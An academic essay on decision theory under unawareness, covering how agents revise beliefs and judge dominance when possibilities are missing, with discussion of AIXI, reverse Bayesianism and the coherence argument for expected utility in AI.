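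If the missing state leads to a familiar outcome, the walker can treat it as option uncertainty. For example, someone who has not thought of lorries driving through puddles can still allow that a dry day might end in a soaking. Drechsler finds no easy way to do this when both the state and its outcome are missing. Drechsler also calls a world large if it involves ambiguity or option uncertainty, but only failing to think of hail prevents the walker from listing everything relevant.

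### What unawareness is

The walker who has not thought of hail is unaware of it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book on unawareness, Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness is therefore broad enough to include both someone who forgets to consider health when choosing a career and the early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect.

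An agent can be unaware of options as well as states. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth that may eat it or go on uprooting it by hand. The conservationist thinks the choice depends only on whether the moth will eat the cactus, and hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants instead, or that a targeted chemical might work better than either option. Unawareness does not always lead to a bad result, since the example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did eradicate the cactus.

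Unawareness differs from giving a possibility zero probability. An agent that gives hail zero probability has considered it and ruled it out, and would bet any sum against it to win a penny. An unaware agent has no view about hail, and anyone who offers it such a bet thereby makes it aware. The two agents also learn differently. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hail given some evidence E is

P(hail | E) = P(E | hail) × P(hail) / P(E)

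If P(hail) is zero, the result is zero for any evidence with a positive probability, so an agent that has ruled out hail cannot change its mind by this rule. An agent that has only just thought of hail, however, may immediately consider it likely.

Unawareness also differs from ignorance about a possibility the agent has in mind. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes a state space as a list of "known unknowns". An agent may have no idea how likely these are, and decision theorists have rules for that situation, such as maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is best. In the original table, the worst outcome without the umbrella is a miserable walk and the worst outcome with it is a comfortable one, so maximin favours taking the umbrella. Maximin works without probabilities but still depends on the list of states, so if the walker has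 not thought of hail, the calculation omits the true worst case.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, allow states to be partly on the list by giving each one a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the walker could raise the number for hail without lowering the others. This helps someone who is unsure whether hail belongs on the list, but the walker must think of hail before giving it a number.

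### Whether unawareness is a lack of computation

An agent may also overlook something that its own beliefs imply. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes to model unawareness in general this way. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie of food. This person may never have considered that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. If someone points this out, the person learns what their beliefs imply without getting any new evidence.

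West uses this idea to put a limit on how much an agent should worry about considerations it has missed. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better A is than B. Let R be the expected sum of the squared changes that further reflection would make to that estimate. Assume that the agent cannot predict whether reflection will raise or lower the estimate, because if it could, it should already have adjusted it. The probability that unlimited reflection would reverse the ranking is then at most

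1 / (1 + v²/R)

If R is 1 and v is 3, the probability is at most 10%. If v is 1, the limit rises to 50%. An agent can keep thinking until this limit is low enough. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing. In West's example, the preferred move changes in the 16th and 18th rounds of search, and the engine stops at the 20th.

The formula is sound, but the agent has to estimate R. West does this from past changes of mind, assuming that agents tend to think of the most important considerations first. West concedes that "most important" here means important according to the agent's own model, which may be wrong. For example, someone choosing between two research projects would sensibly leave until last the question of which one their friend Bob finds cooler, but that question may turn out to have mattered most if Bob later becomes an influential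 politician. The commenter Pedro Afonso objected that chess engines' estimates are reliable because developers have trained the engines on huge numbers of games, whereas the future may not resemble anything an agent has seen. West agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is warranted, but stood by the formula.

Chess suits the proposal unusually well because the rules imply every consequence of a move. More thought would have revealed the problem with the beef campaign, but not the greenhouse effect to someone who lacked the necessary physics. West says the most compelling examples of missed considerations involve people who did not yet know important facts. So a lack of computation explains some unawareness, but an agent may also lack the facts or concepts that the computation would require.

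### Refinement, expansion and suspected gaps

An agent's awareness can grow by refinement, which splits an old possibility, or by expansion, which adds a new one outside the old list. The walker refines "downpour" by distinguishing windy downpours from calm ones. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) calls an agent's awareness coarse if the agent's language is too poor to distinguish two or more possibilities, as the walker's was before this refinement.

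Thinking of hail counts as expansion if the walker used "no rain" to mean dry weather, because hail was then not on the list. If "no rain" meant anything other than rain, the list already covered hail, and the walker has now split the old state. One can always make a list formally complete like this, by adding a state that covers everything else. But this would not have helped the walker, because the table assigns a very comfortable walk to every case of no rain.

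Drechsler argues that too coarse a list of possibilities amounts to ambiguity. Suppose the walker gives a downpour a probability of 0.3, and the umbrella fails only in windy downpours. The probability that it fails could then be anything from 0 to 0.3. This fits a walker who has thought of the wind, but one who hasn't has a precise probability and an umbrella that seems reliable, and so has no reason to hesitate.

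An agent that does not suspect that it is unaware of some possibilities will treat its small world as complete, and its choices may satisfy every axiom. An agent that does suspect this is called consciously unaware. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will think of new possibilities, even though they cannot predict which ones. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. Even its proponents admit that current scientific knowledge is not enough to predict the effects of using it worldwide.

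Such a suspicion can affect what an agent does. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) does not know what its missing models of the world are, so it cannot give them a small probability. Instead it estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise, and how much a surprise would be worth. It is drawn to novelty only when it expects little from the actions it already understands. An agent might also keep its options open, which the economist David Kreps treated as a sign that it anticipates unforeseen events. Or it might add a catch-all to its list for possibilities it cannot describe.

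### Whether a very capable AI would be unaware

A very capable AI would presumably forget less than a person and search further. In theory, it might even start with a complete list of possibilities. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives a probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it never has to add one of these later. It discards environments that conflict with its observations and chooses actions with high expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment.

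AIXI's probabilities favour simple environments. In a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, an environment whose shortest simulating program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely. Their objection challenges the weights but does not show that any environment is missing from AIXI's list. An AIXI with bad weights might consider hail extremely unlikely, but it would still have hypotheses that include hail.

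A more serious problem is that no computer can run AIXI, even though every environment on its list is computable. A machine that approximates AIXI has to leave some programs out or stop running them early, so its list is incomplete again. Even the ideal version's list leaves out some worlds, such as one containing another AIXI, which would not be computable.

A real AI is also part of the world it is trying to model. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and can hold the entire game in his mind along with every other game it might be. Emmy lives in the world she acts on and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Her hypotheses therefore don't include the true universe, but many theoretical guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that they do. An AI is in Emmy's position because its hardware takes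 up only part of the world.

A defender of universal priors could reply that a description can be much smaller than what it describes. The laws of physics, for example, might fit into a short program that an AI could store. But the AI could not run that program for the whole universe, itself included, quickly enough to learn what was about to happen. It might have a hypothesis that implies hail without having worked out that hail is possible. It would still be unaware of hail by Steele and Stefánsson's definition, because it could not take hail into account without further reflection. West's proposal fits this AI well. More computing power would reduce its unawareness but never eliminate it.

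*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives another, more modest reason to expect capable AI to be less unaware than people are. It proves that an agent able to generalize across a wide enough range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof shows that the agent's policy encodes such a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't establish what an agent must learn about the hidden parts of its environment. Where learning an accurate model is infeasible, the agent is not guaranteed to generalize to long tasks. An AI that handles long tasks well in a familiar field has therefore probably captured much of what matters there. But this is little evidence about its awareness in unfamiliar situations, where Bales's argument also gave the least reason to expect an AI to approximate an expected utility maximizer.

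Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is, broadly, the ability to specify a realistic state space. By that standard, a very capable AI would have a better list of possible states than a person, though not necessarily a complete one. A list that is too short can make a good action look dominated. For example, taking the umbrella would look dominated to a walker who considers only dry weather. Dominitz and Manski add that a list can be too long, so that the agent keeps an action it should have ruled out.

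## Avoiding dominated choices without knowing every option

According to premise 1 of the coherence argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility can end up choosing dominated strategies. In a small world, an agent can check whether a strategy is dominated by comparing it with every alternative in every state. In a large world, this comparison omits alternatives and states the agent has not thought of, and the result can change when the agent thinks of them.

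### Dominance depends on the list

Dominitz and Manski give the standard definition of weak dominance. Let w(c, s) be how well action c turns out in state s. Action d weakly dominates action c if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every state s on the agent's list, and w(d, s) > w(c, s) for at least one. The definition also depends on a list of actions, because d has to be on it.

Suppose the walker who is deciding about an umbrella could wear a raincoat instead. The raincoat is slightly less trouble than the umbrella in mild, dry weather and just as good in rain. In hot sun, though, the umbrella gives shade and the raincoat is stifling. The utilities are:

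| | Mild and dry | Drizzle | Downpour | Hot sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take neither | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Wear the raincoat | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

If the walker has thought of neither the raincoat nor hot sun, nothing dominates taking the umbrella. Once the walker thinks of the raincoat, it dominates the umbrella because it does better in mild, dry weather and equally well in rain. If the walker then thinks of hot sun, the umbrella is worth considering again.

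A new option may dominate an old one, but any option that was already dominated stays dominated. A new state can end that dominance if the dominated option does better there. It can make one old option dominate another only if the two tied in every state already on the list, because an option that did better in some old state still does better there. Both rules assume that the agent scored its options correctly in the old states.

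Dominitz and Manski report that nearly all researchers agree an agent should discard dominated actions if identifying them requires no resources. A walker who follows this advice but hasn't thought of hot sun will discard the umbrella, even though it is the best choice on a hot day.

An agent whose list of states is too long makes the opposite mistake. Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. Suppose doctors try a new treatment and follow up 70% of the patients, of whom 60% recovered. The old treatment is known to cure 50%. The confirmed recoveries make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all patients. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 30% might have recovered, so the true recovery rate lies between 42% and 72%.

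If the doctors assume that the missing patients did as well as the others, the rate is 60% and the new treatment dominates the old one. If they allow for every possibility, neither treatment dominates. If they have good reason to believe that at least 40% of the missing patients recovered, the rate is at least 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and the new treatment dominates again.

Enrolling more patients would not narrow the range if the same share dropped out. The doctors need a different kind of data or a credible assumption about the missing patients. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built on current machine learning will do better than people at developing such assumptions. A future AI might prove them wrong, but applying more computing power to the same records would not settle which treatment is better.

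### Losing to someone who knows the offers

Gustafsson counts a money pump against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew every offer in advance. The dean's two schemes for the academic with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A illustrate this condition. In one, the dean charges a dollar for each of three trades. In the other, the dean first asks for a dollar to end the matter. The swaps that would follow, of A for B and then of A for C, are free.

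| | The academic knows every offer in advance | The academic considers only the current offer |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar for each trade | Ends with C, one dollar poorer | Ends with A, three dollars poorer |
| A dollar to end the matter | Ends with A, one dollar poorer | Ends with C, no poorer |

An academic without foresight loses three dollars in the paid trades but avoids the scheme designed for people with foresight. They don't know that the dean will offer C, so they see no reason to pay for a contract they already hold. They also turn down B, and are then pleasantly surprised when the dean offers C.

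By Gustafsson's standard, the only loss that counts against the academic's preferences is the dollar they pay when they know every offer. In that case they know as much as the dean and reason correctly, so their preferences must be at fault. Gustafsson adds that the argument is against the cycle in those preferences, not the decision to pay, because the cycle makes paying sensible given what the academic expects to do later.

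The academic's cyclic preferences and ignorance of the later offers together caused the three-dollar loss. Transitive preferences would have prevented it without any foresight. If an agent's preferences are transitive and each trade gives it something it prefers to what it had, it must end up with something it prefers to what it started with. Coherence therefore offers some protection even to an agent that doesn't know what offers will come, though the agent may still miss something better.

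### The branch the agent refused

Petersen gives an example of this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a study of agents with preferential gaps. An agent can go "up" and get A, or go "down" and choose between B and A+, an improved version of A. The agent is unaware of A+ and thinks going down leads only to B.

Suppose A is a job offer, A+ is the same offer with a higher salary, and B is the candidate's present job. The employer will offer A+ if the candidate turns down A, but it has never occurred to the candidate that anyone negotiates. A and B are each worth 10 to the candidate, and A+ is worth 11.

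| | What the candidate thinks it leads to | What it really leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A (10) | A (10) |
| Decline | B (10) | A choice between B (10) and A+ (11) |

The candidate's preferences are complete and transitive. Since A and B look equally good, the candidate may accept, and then learn from a colleague that declining would have led to a better offer. On the full list of options, accepting is worse than declining and then taking A+. If the present job were worth only 9, the candidate would have to accept to maximize expected utility.

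A candidate who had thought of negotiating could have weighed its chance of success. With the present job worth 9, declining is better if the chance of a higher offer is above one half. The unaware candidate can't make this calculation. Petersen attributes the regret to unawareness, since complete preferences don't prevent it. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B could make the same mistake, even if it followed Petersen's proposed choice rule for such agents.

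This example does not refute premise 1, which says that agents who violate expected utility are open to dominated strategies, not that agents who conform to it are safe from them. But Hájek's point about Dutch books applies here too. The threat of a loss is a reason to obey a rule only if obeying it removes the threat. Coherence removes the threat for an agent that can foresee its options, but not for the candidate.

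### Betting against someone with a longer list

A coherent agent can also make a dominated choice because it has overlooked a possible state. Suppose Ash and Birch are the only candidates in an election, and an agent has a credence of 0.6 that Ash will win and 0.4 that Birch will. The credences sum to 1, so by Kemeny and Lehman's result no set of bets on these two possibilities can guarantee the agent a loss. But a bookmaker knows that a court may annul the election, which the agent has not considered. The bookmaker charges the agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ash wins, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if Birch wins. The agent breaks even if either candidate wins and loses $1 if the election is annulled, so buying both tickets is never better than buying neither, and is worse if the election is annulled.

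| | Ash wins | Birch wins | Court annuls the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both tickets | 0 | 0 | −$1 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent sees a tie because it has only the first two possibilities in mind. Across the full list of possibilities, buying neither ticket dominates buying both. If the bookmaker sells the pair for 99 cents, the agent will think it is making a certain profit of one cent, when it is actually risking 99 cents to win one cent.

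This is not a Dutch book, because the agent doesn't lose if either candidate wins. It also differs from an ordinary bet against someone better informed. If a bookmaker who knows that Ash will win buys the Ash ticket from the agent for 60 cents, the agent loses 40 cents, but it would have made 60 if Birch had won. The agent that buys both tickets for a dollar can lose but cannot gain. The bookmaker has to keep quiet about the court, since even offering a bet on annulment would make the agent aware of it. If the agent finds out midway and changes its credences, it also has to find a way to do so without exposing itself to a Dutch book over time.

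### The complete class theorem with a circumstance missing

Since the complete class theorem concerns dominance directly, it might seem better able to support premise 1. Demski argues in *Complete Class* that it gives decision theory a more purely consequentialist foundation than the usual axioms or Dutch books do. But the theorem covers only a fixed list of circumstances. In the earlier example these were wet and dry weather, and tossing a coin between two specialized policies dominated a cautious one. Suppose the list left out floods:

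| | Wet | Dry | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-weather policy | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Dry-weather policy | 0 | 5 | −100 |
| Coin toss between them | 2.5 | 2.5 | −100 |
| Cautious policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once the agent considers floods, the coin toss no longer dominates the cautious policy. The cautious policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, such as a 1% chance of a flood and equal chances of wet and dry weather. With those probabilities, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.99 × 2.5 − 0.01 × 100 = 1.475, and the cautious policy has an expected utility of 2. An agent that had not thought of floods would have discarded the cautious policy as dominated.

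The theorem still holds for each list. If the agent's policy is undominated on the short list, it will stay undominated when circumstances are added, as long as the agent's options stay the same and no other policy ties with it in every circumstance on the short list. The election tickets tied in this way.

But in a large world, avoiding dominated strategies doesn't rule out the worst mistakes. The wet-weather policy remains undominated even with floods on the list, because nothing beats it in wet weather. It even maximizes expected utility if floods are rare enough. An agent could follow it without violating the theorem's conditions and still lose 100 in a flood.

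### Savage's axioms in infinite state spaces

The axioms of Savage's theorem require infinitely many states. Even an agent with a complete list of these states can satisfy all the axioms and still be indifferent between two acts when one is better in every state.

Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, describes an agent for whom the possible states of the world are the positive integers, as if someone drew a positive whole number at random with no upper limit. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to an even number and 1/7 to a multiple of seven, but zero to any single number or finite set of numbers. One act pays 1/n dollars if the number is n, and another pays nothing. The first act is better whatever the number, but its expected value is zero. It pays more than a cent only if the number is below 100, which has probability zero, so its expected value can't exceed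 a cent. The same is true for any smaller sum. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is proportional to money is therefore indifferent between the two acts, and may choose the one that pays nothing.

This can happen because Savage's probabilities need only be finitely additive: for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of such events. It rules out the random integer, because the integers' zero probabilities would have to add up to 1.

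Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that violations like the one in this example are the usual result when utilities can vary continuously. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, which presents joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that when utilities can vary this way, any preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms on a countably infinite set of states must violate strict dominance. For larger infinite sets, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility, an optional axiom of set theory.

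The violations are limited, though. Wakker found that they disappear if acts have only finitely many possible outcomes, and that an agent who satisfies the axioms never strictly prefers the dominated act. Stinchcombe adds that such an act is barely dominated, since for any sum of money, however small, the agent is certain that choosing the act would cost less than that.

A money pump that Adams published in 1962 is more serious. In Stinchcombe's version, the agent gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2 although one of the numbers is certain to come up. A bookmaker offers a separate bet on each number. The bet on 1 pays the agent 25 cents for certain and costs it, say, 90 cents if 1 comes up, an expected cost of 22.5 cents. The bet on 2 pays 12.5 cents and costs 90 cents if 2 comes up, and so on. Each bet is favourable, but an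 agent that takes all of them collects 50 cents and pays 90 cents whichever number comes up, a sure loss of 40 cents. The sure loss requires infinitely many bets, because any finite selection is still favourable. Gustafsson's own money pumps avoid these difficulties by considering only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes.

The usual reply is to require countable additivity, which ensures that moving to a better act raises expected utility whenever the improvement occurs in an event with positive probability. Villegas obtained countable additivity in 1964 by adding a continuity condition to Savage's axioms (*On rereading Savage*, 2021). Savage had not required it because he knew of no argument for it, but Liu finds his reason inconclusive in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism* (2020).

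Savage's theory was meant to let an agent rank every act. Under this reply the agent no longer can, because some sets of states have no probability. Stinchcombe points out that the agent can still evaluate an act after changing its outcome in any single state, so the restriction is less severe than it sounds. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists other repairs, such as adding dominance as an axiom or restricting the acts, outcomes or states. Anyone who cites Savage's theorem in support of premise 1 needs one of these repairs. None of this predicts how real AI systems will behave, since a computer can distinguish only finitely many outcomes.

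Stinchcombe resolves the paradoxes by adding states. In Adams's example, the missing half of the probability goes to new states in which none of the original numbers comes up. In those states the agent collects 50 cents and pays nothing, so taking all the bets is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 5 cents on average. The loss is certain only if the new states are left out. However, these states are mathematical limits of the old events, not possibilities that someone forgot, like hail.

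### What coherence still buys

For an agent in a large world, premise 1 can mean at most that violating the axioms exposes the agent to strategies it could recognize as dominated from its own list. Coherence is still worth having. A job candidate who knows about both offers and accepts the one with the lower salary can't blame the mistake on missing information.

People who judge an AI's choices also rely on their own lists of possibilities. Someone who has not thought of hot sun will see the walker take an umbrella instead of a raincoat and conclude that the walker chose a dominated option. For the same reason, an AI could look incoherent to its overseers because it has thought of more possibilities than they have. If it has thought of fewer, it might satisfy every axiom given its own list and still choose something its overseers can see is plainly worse than an alternative. Arbital's prediction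 that humans will be unable to foresee large violations in an advanced AI therefore depends on the AI having thought of every possibility humans would use to spot one.

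## Revising beliefs when new possibilities appear

The agent that bought both election tickets had a credence of 0.6 that Ash would win and 0.4 that Birch would. Suppose it then realizes that a court may annul the election. It has no new evidence about the court, the candidates or the voters, but it now has three possibilities instead of two. Its old credences add up to 1, so they leave no probability for the third.

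Bayesians have a rule for how an agent should change its credences when it gains evidence, and one argument for the rule is that breaking it exposes the agent to sure loss. If a similar argument covered awareness growth, anyone who knew a coherent agent's credences could predict much of what it would believe after thinking of something new. Coherence would then constrain the agent's beliefs over time, even in a large world.

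### Why conditionalization gives no answer

Bayesians call updating by Bayes' rule "conditionalization". If an agent learns for certain that E is true, and learns nothing else, its new credence in any proposition X should equal its old credence in X given E.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, describes someone who has a credence of 3/12 that their friend Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that Jan is a centrist and 7/12 that Jan is a conservative. When they learn that Jan is not a conservative, they divide the other two credences by their total of 5/12, which gives 3/5 and 2/5. The ratio of liberal to centrist stays at 3 to 2. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this a "conservative" change, because the agent holds fixed whatever the evidence does not directly affect.

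The rule doesn't help the agent in the election example. Its credence in "Ash or Birch wins" is already 1, and conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Annulment would therefore get a credence of zero and stay at zero, as hail does for someone who has ruled it out. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that physicists who reasoned this way could never have accepted Einstein's general theory of relativity.

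Some Bayesians think they can avoid the problem. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that a standard Bayesian agent always has some credence in "something else", so thinking of annulment only splits a possibility it already had. The agent must then assign a number to "something else", and many philosophers doubt that it has any basis for choosing one. Other Bayesians hold that any body of evidence justifies exactly one set of credences. As Pettigrew notes, they can tell the agent to forget its old credences and work out the right ones for the longer list. Bayesians who think that evidence leaves an agent some freedom in choosing its credences still have to say how the new ones should relate to the old.

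### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known answer in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had in mind, the ratio of its credences in them should not change when it becomes aware of others. With P for the old credences and P⁺ for the new ones:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

In the election example, the ratio of the agent's credence in Ash to its credence in Birch is 3 to 2. If the agent gives annulment 0.1, it must divide the remaining 0.9 in that ratio, which gives 0.54 and 0.36. If it gives annulment 0.5, the candidates get 0.3 and 0.2. The rule doesn't determine how much credence annulment should get. If the agent then learned that there would be no annulment, conditionalization would return its credences to 0.6 and 0.4, so in this case the rule is conditionalization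 in reverse.

When an agent splits a possibility into more specific ones, the rule implies that its old credences stay the same. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) describes an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley in which someone has a credence of 0.2 in cold, cloudy weather and then considers humidity for the first time. They should still give cold, cloudy weather 0.2, but now divide that between humid and non-humid weather.

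Keeping the ratios between old probabilities is often sensible. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who thinks tonight's film at the local cinema is twice as likely to be in German as in French. Realizing that the film could be a drama, as well as a thriller or a comedy, seems to give them no reason to change that ratio. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the theory to cover discoveries that also rule out states the agent used to think possible.

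### The second tenant and the other side of the coin

In Mahtani's main counterexample, a guest is in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the guest's credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant.

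Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of the credence in "landlord" to the credence in "a tenant" to stay at 1 to 1. The singer must be one or the other, so each keeps a credence of 0.5. The ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" must also stay at 1 to 1, so Bob keeps 0.5 too. This leaves a credence of zero for the second tenant.

A more natural response is to lower the credences in the landlord and Bob equally. But Mahtani adds a case with the same structure that calls for a different response. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then realize that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. Their credence in heads should stay at 0.5, and only their credence in the lion should fall. Reasonable credences for the two cases might be:

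| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second tenant | not considered | 0.2 | Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Any tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The starting credences follow the same pattern in both cases, so no formula that uses only those credences can give the right answer in both. The right answers differ because of what people know about coins and flats. A fair coin lands tails half the time however many designs there are, but a second tenant is another person who might be singing.

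Mahtani concludes that the guest already had some attitude to a second tenant before consciously considering one. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals a second tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, but a frequent overnight visitor who was close friends with Bob and the landlord would be astonished. Neither had considered a second tenant, so their conscious credences can't explain the difference. Mahtani does not try to extend this account to radically new concepts, and it would be hard to apply to physicists who had never heard of relativity. Where it does apply, predicting how someone will revise their credences requires knowing about dispositions that can't be inferred from those credences.

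Pettigrew's counterexample also uses Jan. This time the friend starts with a credence of 1/3 each that Jan is liberal, centrist or conservative, then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. The friend knows nothing about how common any of these views are, so they might reasonably give each of the four a credence of 1/4, as they would have if they had known of all four from the start. Their credence that Jan is a liberal of some kind then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the ratio of their credence in liberal to conservative changes from 1:1 to 2:1.

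One could object that ordoliberals should not get an equal share of credence because they are only a subcategory of liberals, much as lions are one species within a genus. Pettigrew replies that the ranking of political categories is itself a matter of politics, so it is no evidence of how common the views are. Under equal division, learning of a third kind of liberal would, awkwardly, raise the credence in "liberal" to 3/5. But Pettigrew needs to claim only that rationality permits equal division, not that it requires it.

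Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples don't rely on equal division. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This would explain what you saw, so an affair seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before.

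A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide the change into two steps. First you think of the party and keep your old ratios, and then you learn something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing triggers the second step, because you receive no further evidence after thinking of the party.

They also reject a weaker rule, which would hold fixed the agent's credences conditional on its old list being complete. In the coin example, the old list contained heads and the lion. The agent's old credence in the lion was 0.5, but its new credence in the lion, given that one of these two comes up, is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

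Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for revising credences after unexpected awareness growth. A new possibility can change how the old ones bear on each other, so there is no clear boundary between the credences it affects and those it does not. An agent should still keep the ratio between its credences in two old possibilities when the new one favours neither over the other, but it must judge for itself when that holds.

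### Attempts to repair the rule

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save reverse Bayesianism by dividing belief revision into two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out how the possibilities on its new list correspond to those on its old one. In belief extension, it assigns credences to the new list, using a rule such as reverse Bayesianism.

Mahtani's cases show why the first stage matters. Before the guest thought of a second tenant, "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same possibility. If the guest matches that old possibility with "Bob", keeping the ratio gives Bob and the landlord equal credences. If the person watching the coin matches the old possibility with "tails", keeping the ratio leaves heads at 0.5. Both answers are now right, but they depend mostly on how the agent matched the possibilities. Roussos suggests that agents should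 match conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning that the discovery has not disturbed. He works this out for a special case, but two agents could still disagree about what the discovery has disturbed.

Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its prior. The agent has several candidate priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one it trusts most. When its awareness grows, it applies reverse Bayesianism to every candidate and to its confidence in them, and may then trust a different one most. Suppose its preferred prior favours Ash by 3 to 2 and its second choice favours Birch by 3 to 2. If thinking of annulment makes it switch, an observer will see the ratio reverse, even though the agent applied reverse Bayesianism throughout. Romanovskiy also accepts that the rule has exceptions, but keeps it as part of a more general procedure.

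### Extending the arguments for conditionalization

Pettigrew also asks whether the arguments for conditionalization can be extended to awareness growth. He examines six of them, which form three pairs. One argument in each pair concerns the practical value of an agent's decisions and the other concerns the accuracy of its credences. All six support conditionalization when an agent gains evidence, but when its awareness grows they support three different norms:

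| Type of argument | Why it supports conditionalization | What it supports when awareness grows |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Planning to conditionalize has the highest expected value. | Anything Goes: the old credences place no limit on the new ones. |
| Guaranteed loss | Any other plan leads to a guaranteed loss of money or accuracy. | Weak Reflection Principle: the old credences must be a weighted average of those the agent's plan might lead to. |
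| Best response | Once the evidence is in, the old credences favour conditionalizing. | Conservatism for refinement: the agent keeps its old credences in everything it had already considered. Anything Goes for expansion. |

Peter Brown published the practical version of the best-plan argument in 1976. In it, an agent lists the evidence it might receive and plans a response to each piece. Before an election, for example, it can plan how to respond to a poll that favours Ash or one that favours Birch. But it cannot plan how to respond to first thinking that the election might be annulled, because it would have to think of annulment to put it in the plan.

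Pettigrew sees two ways around this obstacle. A plan could be a disposition that the agent has without knowing it, or a device that someone else uses afterwards to judge whether the agent responded rationally. But either way, calculating a plan's expected value requires its value in every state. In Brown's argument, each state determines what evidence the agent will get, and so which beliefs the plan prescribes. "Ash wins" and "Birch wins" do not determine whether the agent will think of annulment, so the plan's expected value can't be calculated. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's version of the argument, which concerns accuracy, fails for the same reason.

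An evaluator could fill the gap by adding credences about how the agent's awareness might grow. If the added credences extend the agent's old ones, the calculation supports Conservatism. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question by assuming that the new credences should be judged from the standpoint of the old ones.

The sure-loss argument, which comes from David Lewis, is closest to the money pumps and Dutch books behind the coherence argument. Extended to cases where new possibilities appear, it supports the Weak Reflection Principle, which Pettigrew finds too weak. Suppose someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. If they come to distinguish socialists from communists, they will assign 3/12 to socialist, 2/12 to communist and 7/12 to the right. If they instead come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives, they will assign 2/12 to social conservative,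 3/12 to fiscal conservative and 7/12 to the left. Their credence in the left will become either 5/12 or 7/12, which average to 1/2, so the principle is satisfied. Yet it is bizarre that merely noticing two kinds of leftist should make them less confident that Jan is on the left.

The principle also restricts only an agent's plans for revising its beliefs, and an agent usually has no plan for how to respond when it thinks of something unexpected. If an evaluator supplies a plan afterwards, almost any change in belief is acceptable. For example, a jump in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 satisfies the principle if the agent would have dropped to 0.1 had its awareness grown in another way, and the evaluator is free to assume this.

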